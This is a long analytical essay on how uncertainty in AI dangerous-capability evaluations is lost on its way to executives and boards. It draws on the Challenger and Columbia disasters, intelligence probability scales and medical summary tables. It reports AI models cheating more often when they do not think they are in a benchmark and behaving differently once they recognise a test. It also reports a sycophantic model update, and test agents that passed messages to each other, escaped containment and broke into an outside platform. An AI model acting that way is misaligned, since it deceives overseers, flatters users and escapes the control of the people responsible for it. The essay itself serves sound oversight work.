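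A small outside experiment suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task designed to tempt it into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 percent of runs without the line and 53 percent with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task for this comparison, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Telling a model that it is in a benchmark may also affect it differently from letting it work this out. Still, Anthropic could run the same comparison on its own audit scenarios and report the difference beside the 43 percent.

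Sometimes testers decide that no wording would make a result safe to pass on. Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios that tempted it to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model had often remarked that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to be representative. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give any alignment assessment of another model, for much the same reason.

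Withholding a number prevents anyone from quoting it without its caveat, but it also prevents other researchers from judging the evidence. A company could instead publish the number and record the conclusion as "insufficient evidence". Anyone summarizing the report would then have to repeat that conclusion, because the report would contain no reassuring one.

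## Turning results into a judgement of risk

A tester can end a report with "insufficient evidence", but the company still has to choose the model's safeguards. In the network test, the true success rate could be from zero to 26 percent, and the threshold was 20 percent. Executives have to treat the model as either over or under the threshold, and the record of their decision won't show the doubt unless somebody writes it down.

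When a test result is unclear, the choice of safeguards depends on the burden of proof. The model gets ordinary safeguards if testers have to show that it is dangerous, and strong ones if they have to show that it isn't.

### Three statements that sound alike

| Statement about the threshold | What makes it true | In the network test |
|---|---|---|
| "We found no evidence that the model is over it" | No test, however weak, showed this | True |
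| "We can rule out that the model is over it" | A model over it would very probably have done better | False, because the bound is 26 percent |
| "We cannot rule out that the model is over it" | The tests were not strong enough to exclude it | True |

The first and third statements both accurately describe the same 60 failures, so a writer can use either the reassuring one or the alarming one without saying anything false. "We found no evidence" would be just as true if the company had made two attempts, or none. "We cannot rule out" gives no probability, so it is true whether the chance is 3 percent or 90 percent.

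Even "rule out" needs a standard, because no test can show that the risk is zero. In 2025, Anthropic set its rule-out zone below 50 percent and its rule-in zone above 80 percent for two virology tasks given to Claude Opus 4. Scores in between called for more evaluation. Three zones keep the doubt visible for one step longer than a single cut-off does, but somebody still has to decide what to do with a model that scores in the middle.

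### When the caveat holds most of the risk

Suppose that reviewers of another model think there is a 2 percent chance that it is over the threshold if the elicitation was adequate, and a 40 percent chance if it was not. They also think there is a 20 percent chance that it was not. The overall chance is then:

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 40% = 1.6% + 8% = 9.6%

The caveat about elicitation accounts for 8 of the 9.6 percentage points in the reviewers' risk estimate, though the next writer may see it as a small qualification to the main finding. If the writer drops it, the reported risk falls to 2 percent, about a fifth of the reviewers' estimate.

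Whether this changes the decision depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Suppose that releasing a model over the threshold with ordinary safeguards would do damage equal to 20 times the cost of strong safeguards, and that strong safeguards would prevent all of it. The company should then add strong safeguards whenever the chance that the model is over the threshold is above 1 in 20, or 5 percent. It would use ordinary safeguards at 2 percent and strong ones at 9.6 percent. If the damage were 1,000 times the cost, the cut-off would be 0.1 percent, and the caveat would not change the decision because both estimates are well above that.

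The same figures can be used to calculate how much the company should be willing to spend on finding out whether the elicitation was adequate. Suppose the strong safeguards cost 1 unit. Without further testing, the company should pay for them. If it first found out whether the elicitation was adequate, then four times in five it could release the model with ordinary safeguards, at an expected loss of 0.4 units (2 percent of 20). Otherwise it would pay for the strong safeguards. The average cost would be 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52 units. The company should therefore be willing to spend up to 1 − 0.52 = 0.48 units on finding out, but a director who reads only "2 percent" would see no reason to spend anything.

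All three inputs are opinions, and the overall risk is sensitive to the least well supported of them. If the chance of inadequate elicitation were 5 percent instead of 20, the overall risk would be 3.9 percent and ordinary safeguards would be enough. Two honest reviewers could easily differ by that much. AI companies do not appear to publish such probabilities with their risk determinations, so outsiders can't tell how much of a stated risk comes from doubts about the test.

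### Claude Opus 4 and the precautionary safeguards

Anthropic's policy in May 2025 allowed baseline safeguards only for a model "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds, so an unclear result required stronger ones. That month the company released Claude Opus 4 under the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, a stronger set of safeguards meant to stop people from using the model to make weapons of mass destruction and from stealing its weights. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them.

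In one trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63 percent, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. The result was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to that threshold to rule out the need for ASL-3.

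With groups this small, that was sensible. Anthropic reported a spread of 13 points around both averages. If this was the standard deviation among participants, and each group had nine people, the 95 percent interval for the ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6, and its upper end is well above the limit. A director who read "uplift was below our limit" would have been puzzled to see the company activate its strongest safeguards so far.

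Other results were mixed. Opus 4 scored 83 percent on one of the virology tasks, above the rule-in line, and 72 percent on the other. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than the previous model and far below the 27 that would have worried Anthropic.

Anthropic was less cautious with Claude Sonnet 4, which it released on the same day with baseline safeguards. The model scored 55 and 63.5 percent on the virology tasks, which put it in the middle zone on both. Anthropic correctly noted that it "remains below our rule-in threshold", but the scores did not rule it out either. The company had other grounds for its decision, including a ratio of 1.70 in the planning trial and a favourable review by outside experts. It also disclosed that the trial had used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable.

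Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gave two reasons for activating the protections before the company had determined whether Opus 4 required them. The company wanted them ready before they were needed, and it expected to improve them through use. It was still evaluating the model and might return to the baseline safeguards, so the doubt had a practical consequence and was more than a disclaimer.

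Readers could still miss the caveat. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* said the announcement was of "Claude 4 Opus reaching ASL-3", then gave the caveat in the next sentence. ASL-3 is the name of a set of safeguards, but it sounds like a grade given to the model. Quoting only the first sentence would suggest that Anthropic had found that the model needed those safeguards, when it had applied them as a precaution.

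Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* asked whether the evaluations supported the decision. Under the policy of the time, it was enough that they failed to show Opus 4 was safely below the threshold, even if they did not show it was dangerous. Weak evaluations can easily meet that standard. A company that has to prove safety therefore has a reason to improve its tests, because better ones might spare it some expensive safeguards, while a company that waits for proof of danger has a reason not to improve them.

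Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, says the old version defined capability levels and the safeguards required at each. When a policy links levels to safeguards in this way, an informed reader of "we cannot rule out ASL-3" knows what will follow. Otherwise, the writer has to state the consequence as well as the doubt.

### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to "meets"

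OpenAI's policy is less definite about the burden of proof. If a model's automated test scores stay below preset levels, the company's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model is under the threshold and recommend no further action. But OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, so a weak test could lead the group to conclude wrongly that the model is under the threshold. Staff do begin work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold. More recently, OpenAI reported that it had treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence, though it described this as an abundance of caution rather than a rule.

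On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached Critical cyber capability. A model has this capability, as OpenAI defines it, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's framework called for halting further development of such a model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not wait to establish whether Astra had reached this level. At the same time as the announcement, it paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and extended its monitoring of the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) kept "cannot rule out" in its opening sentence.

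By September 1, "cannot rule out" had become "meets", this time because OpenAI had gathered more evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which experts set Astra to attack real software and supervised it without offering any ideas. Astra broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's defences, so they had Astra adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

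Some of the other evidence was weaker. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of writing exploits, but OpenAI thought the score might be inflated because the model remembered old vulnerabilities. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the previous model, and discovered previously unknown flaws in browsers and phones. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, so the determination required some extrapolation, though not an unreasonable amount.

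The safety overview at the front of the system card contains none of these caveats. It has "meets our Critical threshold" where the detailed section has "we believe that Astra meets" it. Irregular's failure to break fully hardened targets appears only in the detailed section. Leaving out the caveats made the model look more dangerous, and including them would not have changed the decision to apply strong safeguards. They could still matter to someone who runs a hospital network and wants to know whether thorough hardening is worth the money.

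The biological determination lost more of its caveats. The detailed section says that OpenAI is "treating" Astra as High as a precaution, and that laboratory studies may change this conclusion. Astra exceeded the company's indicative levels on three of four tests, two of which may have become too easy to be informative. One of the three passes also depended on counting refusals as successes, which raised the score from 63 percent to 90, above the indicative level of 80 percent. But the summary at the start of the same chapter says that OpenAI "determined that Astra reaches" the High level. This presents a precaution as a finding, and a reader who stopped at the summary would think that the cyber and biological determinations rested on equally firm evidence.

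The third determination was reassuring. The summary says that Astra "does not reach" the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Since OpenAI calls its results a lower bound on the model's potential, "we did not find that it reaches" would have been more exact.

On September 28, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. That would put the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, which is much the same principle that NASA had in 1986 and abandoned in one evening.

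### The night before the Challenger launch

On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the temperature at the launch site would fall well below freezing overnight. Rubber O-rings sealed the boosters' joints, and cold made the rubber stiff and slow to close a gap. On the coldest launch so far, a year earlier, the rings had been at 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 °C), and hot gas had leaked past some of them. During a telephone conference that evening, Thiokol recommended in writing that NASA not launch Challenger unless the rings were at least that warm.

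NASA's managers objected that the data didn't support a limit of 53 degrees. They had a point, because gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75 degrees. Thiokol's managers conferred in private for about half an hour. The engineers Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson repeated their objections and stopped when they saw nobody was listening. The senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then withdrew its recommendation. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, and all seven people on board died.

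Contractors normally had to convince NASA that their equipment was ready to fly. Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, that this time the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that it was not safe to launch. Lund described the same reversal. The engineers couldn't prove this because nobody had flown in such cold. In its revised assessment that night, Thiokol called the temperature data "not conclusive" for predicting leaks. Under the usual burden of proof, that would have been a reason to wait, but the assessment recommended launching.

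The engineers' evidence was also incomplete, because when they and the managers discussed temperature, they compared the flights with damaged rings and mostly ignored the flights without damage. The commission later included both. All four flights at 63 degrees or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66 degrees or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. The data were much more conclusive than anyone in the conference realised, and with a better chart the engineers might have met even the unfair standard.

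NASA's most senior launch officials, Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, did not know that the conference had taken place. The NASA managers who took part did not tell them about it because they considered the problem solved once Thiokol had changed its position. Moore and Aldrich therefore heard only that Thiokol approved the launch, and did not learn of its original recommendation or its engineers' continuing opposition. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

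The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found a similar gap between engineers and managers when he asked how likely a shuttle was to be lost. Working engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure would mean that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expect to lose only one. The 24 successful flights before Challenger could not have supported that figure, because by the same calculation as for the network test, they rule out only a failure rate above about 12 percent. NASA eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, or about 1 in 68.

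Feynman recalled asking three engineers and their manager to write down their estimates of the space shuttle's chance of failure. The engineers put it at about 1 in 200 or 1 in 300. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it, and that NASA judged reliability from past experience, quality control and engineering judgement. When Feynman pressed him, he gave 1 in 100,000. Without these numbers, all four could have agreed that the shuttle was "very reliable" and not noticed how far apart their estimates were.

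### Sherman Kent's proposal and its successors

Sherman Kent, who led the office that wrote the CIA's national estimates, had run into the same problem in 1951. His office wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what this meant, Kent said he meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence what odds they had meant, and their estimates ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

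In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent proposed assigning probabilities to a few phrases. "Probable" would mean about 75 percent, give or take 12, and "almost certainly not" about 7 percent, give or take 5. He wanted analysts to use "possible" only when they could not estimate the odds, and never to strengthen it with words such as "serious". By his rule, "we cannot rule out" is another way of saying "possible", so it is reasonable when a test has barely begun, but a poor choice once the reviewers have formed a view of the odds.

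Many of Kent's colleagues resisted, and American intelligence agencies went decades without a common scale. The agencies now follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). The 2015 version sets out a seven-step scale, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5 percent) to "almost certain" (95 to 99 percent). Analysts also have to explain the basis for their uncertainty and, where they can, what would change it.

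ICD 203 separates likelihood, which is how probable a claim is, from confidence, which is how strong the evidence behind that judgement is. Analysts may not state both in the same sentence. This rule prevents a common misunderstanding. For example, "We have low confidence that the model is over the threshold" could mean that the reviewers think it probably isn't, or that they think it probably is but have little evidence.

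The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also separates confidence from likelihood. Its 2010 guidance to authors defines five levels of confidence, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. Likelihood has its own scale, which authors generally use only when confidence is high. But AI evaluators will often have a definite opinion about the odds and only weak evidence for it, so they would need to report both the likelihood and their confidence in it.

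None of these scales handles small risks well. The reviewers' two figures, with and without the caveat about elicitation, would come out as follows:

| Scale | 2 percent | 9.6 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Kent | "Almost certainly not" | "Almost certainly not" |
| ICD 203 | "Almost no chance" | "Very unlikely" |
| Climate panel | "Extremely unlikely" or "very unlikely" | "Very unlikely" |

A writer who used Kent's scale could drop a caveat that raises the risk almost fivefold without rewording the conclusion. Only ICD 203 requires a different phrase, and few readers would guess that "very unlikely" can mean a risk several times greater than "almost no chance". The climate panel's bottom category, "exceptionally unlikely", runs from 0 to 1 percent and would include both the engineers' 1 in 200 and the managers' 1 in 100,000. Companies that worry about catastrophes need to distinguish between such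 risks, so they would have to add categories at the bottom of the scale or use numbers.

### Numbers against words

Readers do not always use a published scale. David Budescu and colleagues asked people what probability they thought each of a set of sentences from the climate panel's reports conveyed. The answers tended to be closer to 50 percent than the panel intended, even when people could consult the panel's definitions. In a later version of the study, run in 24 countries, readers showed the same tendency but did better when the numerical range appeared beside the phrase.

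Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested this with the ICD 203 scale in 2019. They randomly assigned 924 people to different versions of a text. When the text contained only the phrases, readers' interpretations matched the official ranges 32 percent of the time. When each phrase was followed by its range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", they matched 66 percent of the time. Neither a link to a table of definitions nor a pop-up note made much difference. A glossary at the back of an evaluation summary would therefore help very little. Even with the ranges in brackets, about a third of interpretations fell outside them, and the participants were not executives working to a release deadline.

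A number is also easier to pass on accurately than a phrase. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed the CIA's plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and wrote that it had a "fair chance" of success. The officer responsible later said he had meant odds of about three to one against. President Kennedy's advisers took the phrase as encouragement, which they could not have done with "25 percent", and the invasion failed within three days.

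In 2017, Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser published experiments with national security professionals in which numerical probabilities made decision-makers less willing to back risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. The usual objection to numbers, that they give guesses a false air of precision, predicts the opposite. But in the same study, people who had to produce the numbers themselves became more overconfident, especially the less skilled ones. Using numbers may therefore help the board but harm the reviewers' judgement, unless the reviewers have had training or some feedback on earlier estimates.

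Precise probabilities can reflect real skill. Friedman and colleagues analysed 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament and found that rounding them to a few broad categories, like those on a scale of words such as "likely", made them less accurate. Those forecasters soon learned whether they were right. Reviewers of dangerous capabilities rarely do, so "about 10 percent" is better than "9.6 percent", which implies more skill than anyone can claim.

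A bare "10 percent" would still hide where the figure came from. Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by giving the phrase and the number together, then the source of the risk, and then the confidence in a sentence of its own:

> The model is very unlikely (about 10 percent) to be over the threshold. Most of this risk comes from a one-in-five chance that our elicitation was inadequate. We have low confidence in these figures, which are the judgement of three reviewers.

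This takes three sentences instead of one, and a later writer could cut the last two. But cutting the second would leave the 10 percent risk unexplained, and a director is likely to ask about it.

Numerical estimates also let readers assess a company's judgement. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" of August 7 was compatible with almost any probability, so nobody could later call it too cautious or too bold. If the company had said 30 or 80 percent, its determination of September 1 would have been a first data point on its judgement. One case proves little, but if a company published such an estimate with every determination, its directors would have a record to check after a few years.

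## Briefing executives and the board

Executives and directors usually hear about a risk from a slide, a page or a few minutes of talk, so a briefing has room for only one or two caveats. In January 2003, engineers had to brief NASA's managers this way on whether the space shuttle Columbia could return safely from orbit.

### The Columbia slide

Shortly after the space shuttle Columbia launched, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Boeing engineers quickly prepared three reports on the possible damage, with 28 slides in total. According to *Professional Issues Assessment 3* (Wadler, 2013), a teaching exercise on the accident, the summaries and main conclusions were optimistic, while the lower bullet points often mentioned doubts.

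The best-known slide is titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". The engineers had used a program called Crater to predict how deeply debris would cut into the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. In tests with small pieces of foam, Crater had predicted more damage than the foam caused. The engineers called this "conservatism" because the errors were on the safe side.

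The decisive caveat is in the last two lines. The first describes the flight condition as "significantly outside of test database", and the second gives the volumes. The foam that hit Columbia had an estimated volume of 1,920 cubic inches (31 litres), 640 times the 3 cubic inches of the foam in the test, so nobody knew whether Crater's errors would still be on the safe side. A manager who read only the title would have been reassured, even though the test provided almost no evidence about this impact.

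The slide's wording was also ambiguous. The statistician Edward Tufte pointed out in *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science* that it uses "significant" or "significantly" five times, with meanings ranging from a measurable effect in a test to damage that could kill the crew.

The caveat became weaker still when a manager summarised the analysis for the senior mission team on January 24. He said the engineers expected significant tile damage but no burn-through, and that there was obviously a lot of uncertainty about the size of the debris and where it had hit. He didn't mention the factor of 640. The chair checked her understanding by asking whether no burn-through meant no catastrophic damage, and he agreed, but nobody asked her to repeat what that conclusion depended on.

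The slide also dealt only with tiles, but the foam had hit the carbon panels on the wing's leading edge. When investigators later fired foam at such a panel, it made a hole about 16 inches (41 centimetres) across. Columbia broke up on its return on February 1, and all seven astronauts died.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that NASA's culture and structure were as responsible for the accident as the foam was. Managers had been losing warnings about foam for months. After foam struck a booster on an earlier flight, the next flight's readiness review mostly restated old assessments, and the review for Columbia's flight did not discuss the strike. The report described information as getting "rolled-up" as it rises through a hierarchy, until weak signals disappear. It also found that managers had refused the engineers' request for photographs of the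 wing in orbit, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the pictures that could have shown it.

The investigation board wrote that it was easy to see how a senior manager could read the slide and not realise that lives were at risk. It was also surprised at how often NASA gave it slides in place of technical reports. A later panel reached a similar conclusion before the shuttles flew again, and Tufte took the two findings together as strong evidence that slides are unsuitable for engineering reports.

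This probably blames the software too much. Neither panel compared slides with reports in an experiment, and the engineers could have put the same misleading title on a typed page. They had also concluded that Columbia would return safely, so a slide that faithfully reported their analysis would still have given the wrong conclusion. But a title such as "We cannot tell from our tests whether this foam broke through" would have made it much harder to refuse the request for photographs.

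### The GPT-4o update

In the best-documented AI case, unlike in Columbia's, the decision-makers knew about the warning. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published an account of the mistake on May 2.

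According to that account, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy that could have measured this. It considered holding the update back based on the testers' impressions alone, but launched it because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

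OpenAI heard the warning and overruled it. Relaying it more faithfully would not have changed the decision, but a more specific warning might have. The decision-makers could not tell from "felt slightly off" what might go wrong, how likely it was or how to check. If a tester had written, "It agreed with me in eight of ten conversations where I was clearly wrong, and the old version did so in three," the company could have repeated that comparison within a day.

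Users tend to like a model that agrees with them, so their approval was poor evidence against sycophancy in particular. A briefing that explained this alongside the user results would have shown that they did not really conflict with the qualitative warnings. OpenAI has since promised to let such warnings block a launch even when the measurements look good. This is sensible, but executives will need a way to tell a serious warning from a vague one.

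### What OpenAI's directors heard

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he returned within a week. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed him, gave her reasons in a podcast the following May. She accused Altman of withholding information for years and sometimes lying to the board (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She said the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. PYMNTS reported her claim that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes.

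Bret Taylor, who chairs the current board, replied that he was disappointed Toner kept returning to these issues. He cited an independent review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the dismissal "was not based on concerns regarding product safety or security", as quoted by Gizmodo. That finding doesn't directly answer Toner, since the directors could have dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him and still have received wrong information about safety processes.

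Former directors and executives repeated some of these complaints under oath in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI came to trial. Toner testified that she was used to the board not being very informed, Lopatto reported in The Verge. Tasha McCauley, another former director, said the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman told it, according to Piedmont Exedra. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal team had cleared a model to skip an internal safety review, according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026).

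The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026), but it was deciding Musk's claims, not whether each of these accounts was accurate. If the accounts are true, they describe missing or false information about how the company worked. None mentions a particular evaluation result that lost its caveat on the way to the board. Better summary pages would do little if a chief executive misled directors. The directors would then need a way to get information without going through management.

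Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, gave more encouraging testimony. According to Fortune (2025), the four-member committee has the authority to halt releases. On May 12, 2026, Kolter told the court that it had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said it had asked many other times for information or more data before its final review, and that some of these requests also caused delays. The coalition Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes this from the trial transcript and adds that Kolter reported no pushback.

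This is evidence that directors at an AI company sometimes refuse to decide on the first version of a briefing. It doesn't show that caveats were lost. The committee may have asked for more data because a briefing left out a limitation, or because it stated one clearly and the directors wanted it resolved. Kolter did not say which models were involved or what the committee was missing.

Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned over OpenAI's change of corporate form and so is not neutral, doubts that the committee has enough help. The committee's members work part-time, and the coalition found no public sign that they have their own staff to oversee the company. When OpenAI made the committee independent of management in 2024, it said that company leaders would brief the committee on the evaluations of major models, so the directors depend largely on the people they oversee. Anthropic's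 directors have at least one other source, because colleagues' feedback must accompany the risk report.

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their restricted environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In May, a team at OpenAI had noticed that agents on separate tasks were leaving each other messages, but did not understand the significance. On June 27, the company's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that it did not need to be stopped. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about either warning before the break-in, so the case can't yet be counted as an example of a lost caveat.

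### Who reports on safety at OpenAI

The people who brief OpenAI's leaders on safety also changed that summer. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left in July. The safety teams moved under Mia Glaese, a vice president who also leads alignment, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her, according to Gizmodo. Mark Chen, the research chief, said OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate.

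In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which OpenAI denied. Three months earlier, Kolter had told a court that the team was one of the groups making up OpenAI's safety staff of about 200, according to Lopatto and Field. The Preparedness team's leader, Dylan Scandinaro, has stayed at the company to work on self-improving AI. TNW, which had not asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, added the denial and left its original article unchanged.

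The dispute is partly about what counts as disbanding a team, but for briefings it matters more how the work is now divided. If separate specialists now write the biological and cyber assessments, somebody has to combine them for the executives, and OpenAI has not made clear who does this or whether the specialists see the result. TNW also gives the counterargument that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. The change created one more point at which a caveat could be lost, but nobody has shown that this has happened.

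Of these cases, only Columbia clearly involves a lost caveat. The record on OpenAI includes an overruled warning, accusations of dishonesty, a committee that asked for more and a reorganisation, but no published briefing to compare with the report behind it. The advice that follows therefore rests mostly on evidence from medicine and intelligence.

### A one-page brief

Suppose the virus test, the network test and the coding-agent test all concerned the same model, and the board had to decide whether to release it with ordinary safeguards. The caveat that could reverse the decision should come first, before any results:

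> We tested the model on networks with one prompt and no added tools. A skilled attacker could push its success rate above our 20 percent threshold, and the model would then need strong safeguards. Repeating the test with better tools would take two weeks.

The findings follow, with the certainty beside each one:

| Finding | How certain | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model failed all 60 attempts on ten networks | Low: the true success rate could be up to 26 percent | One prompt, no added tools |
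| It passed 7 of 20 virus tasks, and the warning threshold is 10 | Low: the true pass rate could be 15 to 59 percent | One attempt at each task |
| It never tampered with its logs in 500 runs | High for tests, low for ordinary work | It may have recognised the tests |

Below the table, the page needs only a recommendation, the names of those who disagree with it, and a reference to the full report. The limitations are already in the table, so they need no separate section.

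Tufte gave NASA similar advice after the Columbia accident. He suggested that its risk analysts replace their slides with one large sheet listing the risks in order, with a column of comments on how they had reached each estimate. He also noticed that their risk model left out errors of analysis and decision-making on the ground, which by his reckoning accounted for about 1.3 of the two shuttle losses. An AI company that keeps count of the mistakes in its evaluations could include the same risk on its page, in a line such as "We found a mistake in one of our last five evaluations".

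Directors should get the page together with the full report. Toyota engineers do something similar, according to a reader's comment on Tufte's website. They fit a problem onto one A3 sheet and bring the supporting documents to the meeting. The reader credited the method with solving a years-old problem in one meeting, though an enthusiast's anecdote is weak evidence. Tufte liked the basic idea but thought it needed detailed examples.

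### Trials of summary tables

Medicine has better evidence. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, puts a "summary of findings" table near the front of its reviews. Each row gives an outcome, the size of the effect and a grade for how certain the evidence is. Sarah Rosenbaum, Claire Glenton and Andrew Oxman tested these tables in two small randomised trials published in 2010.

In the trial that measured understanding, 33 people at a Cochrane meeting received a review with or without the table. With the table, 93 percent answered one question about the results correctly, compared with 44 percent without it. On another question, the figures were 87 and 11 percent. Readers with the table took an average of 90 seconds to find the key information, compared with four minutes for the others. Chance is unlikely to explain differences this large, even in a group this small. In 2016,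 Alonso Carrasco-Labra and colleagues tested a redesigned table with 290 people and found that they understood it better than the standard one, so the layout matters too.

These readers were mostly health professionals and researchers who knew the format or the subject, and they answered questions about results. A director who finds the right number quickly may still give it too much weight. A 2016 review of research on health policymakers, by Jennifer Petkovic and colleagues, found that short summaries were probably easier to understand than full reviews, but that it was unclear whether they led to more use of the evidence. A good briefing page is therefore likely to help directors understand a caveat, but there is much less reason to expect it to change their vote.

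### The author's approval

Someone other than the tester usually writes the final page, so the tester should see it before the board does. The CIA skipped this kind of check in December 2002, when it wrote its conclusions on Iraq's weapons declaration after analysts from other departments had gone home.

Even an imperfect check would help a lot. In the earlier example with four handovers, suppose the tester reads the last version and has an 80 percent chance of restoring each missing caveat. The chance that any one caveat reaches the board then rises from 66 to 93 percent, and the chance that all five reach it rises from 12 to 70 percent. The 80 percent is invented, and a tester who is afraid of the chief executive would restore fewer caveats.

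The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has long used a version of this rule. Governments approve the summary of each report line by line, and the scientists who wrote the report attend to make sure the wording agrees with it. This works well against false statements but less well against omissions. In 2014, governments removed figures from the summary that grouped countries' emissions by income. The figures stayed in the full report and nothing in the summary was untrue, so the scientists had no error to object to.

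A company could avoid this by asking the tester whether anything on the draft page is wrong and whether it leaves out a caveat that could reverse the decision. If it does leave out such a caveat, the writer should have to add it or explain to the board in a sentence why it is missing. The tester should not have a veto over the rest of the page, because testers can be attached to minor points.

### Read-back

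In a read-back, the listener repeats the message in their own words and the speaker corrects any mistakes. Pilots do this with instructions from air traffic control, and hospitals do it with urgent test results. Joan Barenfanger and colleagues asked people who received critical laboratory results by telephone to repeat them, and found errors in 29 of 822 calls (3.5 percent), all of which the laboratory could correct immediately.

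Hospitals have also tested read-back as part of a larger change. Amy Starmer and colleagues studied I-PASS, a method for handing patients from one doctor to another, in nine hospitals. The doctor leaving starts with how ill the patient is and includes what might go wrong and what to do about it. The doctor taking over then summarises what they have heard. Over 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23 percent and preventable harm by 30 percent after the hospitals introduced the method. I-PASS presents information in a similar order to the one-page brief. But the hospitals also trained and observed their staff, and the study compared each hospital only with its own past, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the read-back.

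In a board meeting, a read-back takes a minute or two. After the briefing on the network test, a director might say, "It failed every time, but you used only one prompt. With better tools it might be past our threshold, and then we'd need the strong safeguards." If the director stopped after "It failed every time", the presenter would know that the director had missed the caveat. The Columbia meeting shows that the listener has to repeat the caveat as well as the conclusion. The secretary can record the director's words in the minutes, which would later help show whether the board overruled the caveat or ignored it.

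Many presenters would find it awkward to quiz a chief executive. It would be easier if the chair made the read-back routine for every major release and went first. Directors can also end up just reciting the first line of the page, which is harder to do when the page doesn't answer the question.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues go much further in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026). They worry that companies decide under growing time pressure and that AI can now write a convincing safety case that nobody understands. They want the decision-maker to sign a Personal Understanding Statement, which claims, with evidence, that the signer understands enough to make the decision.

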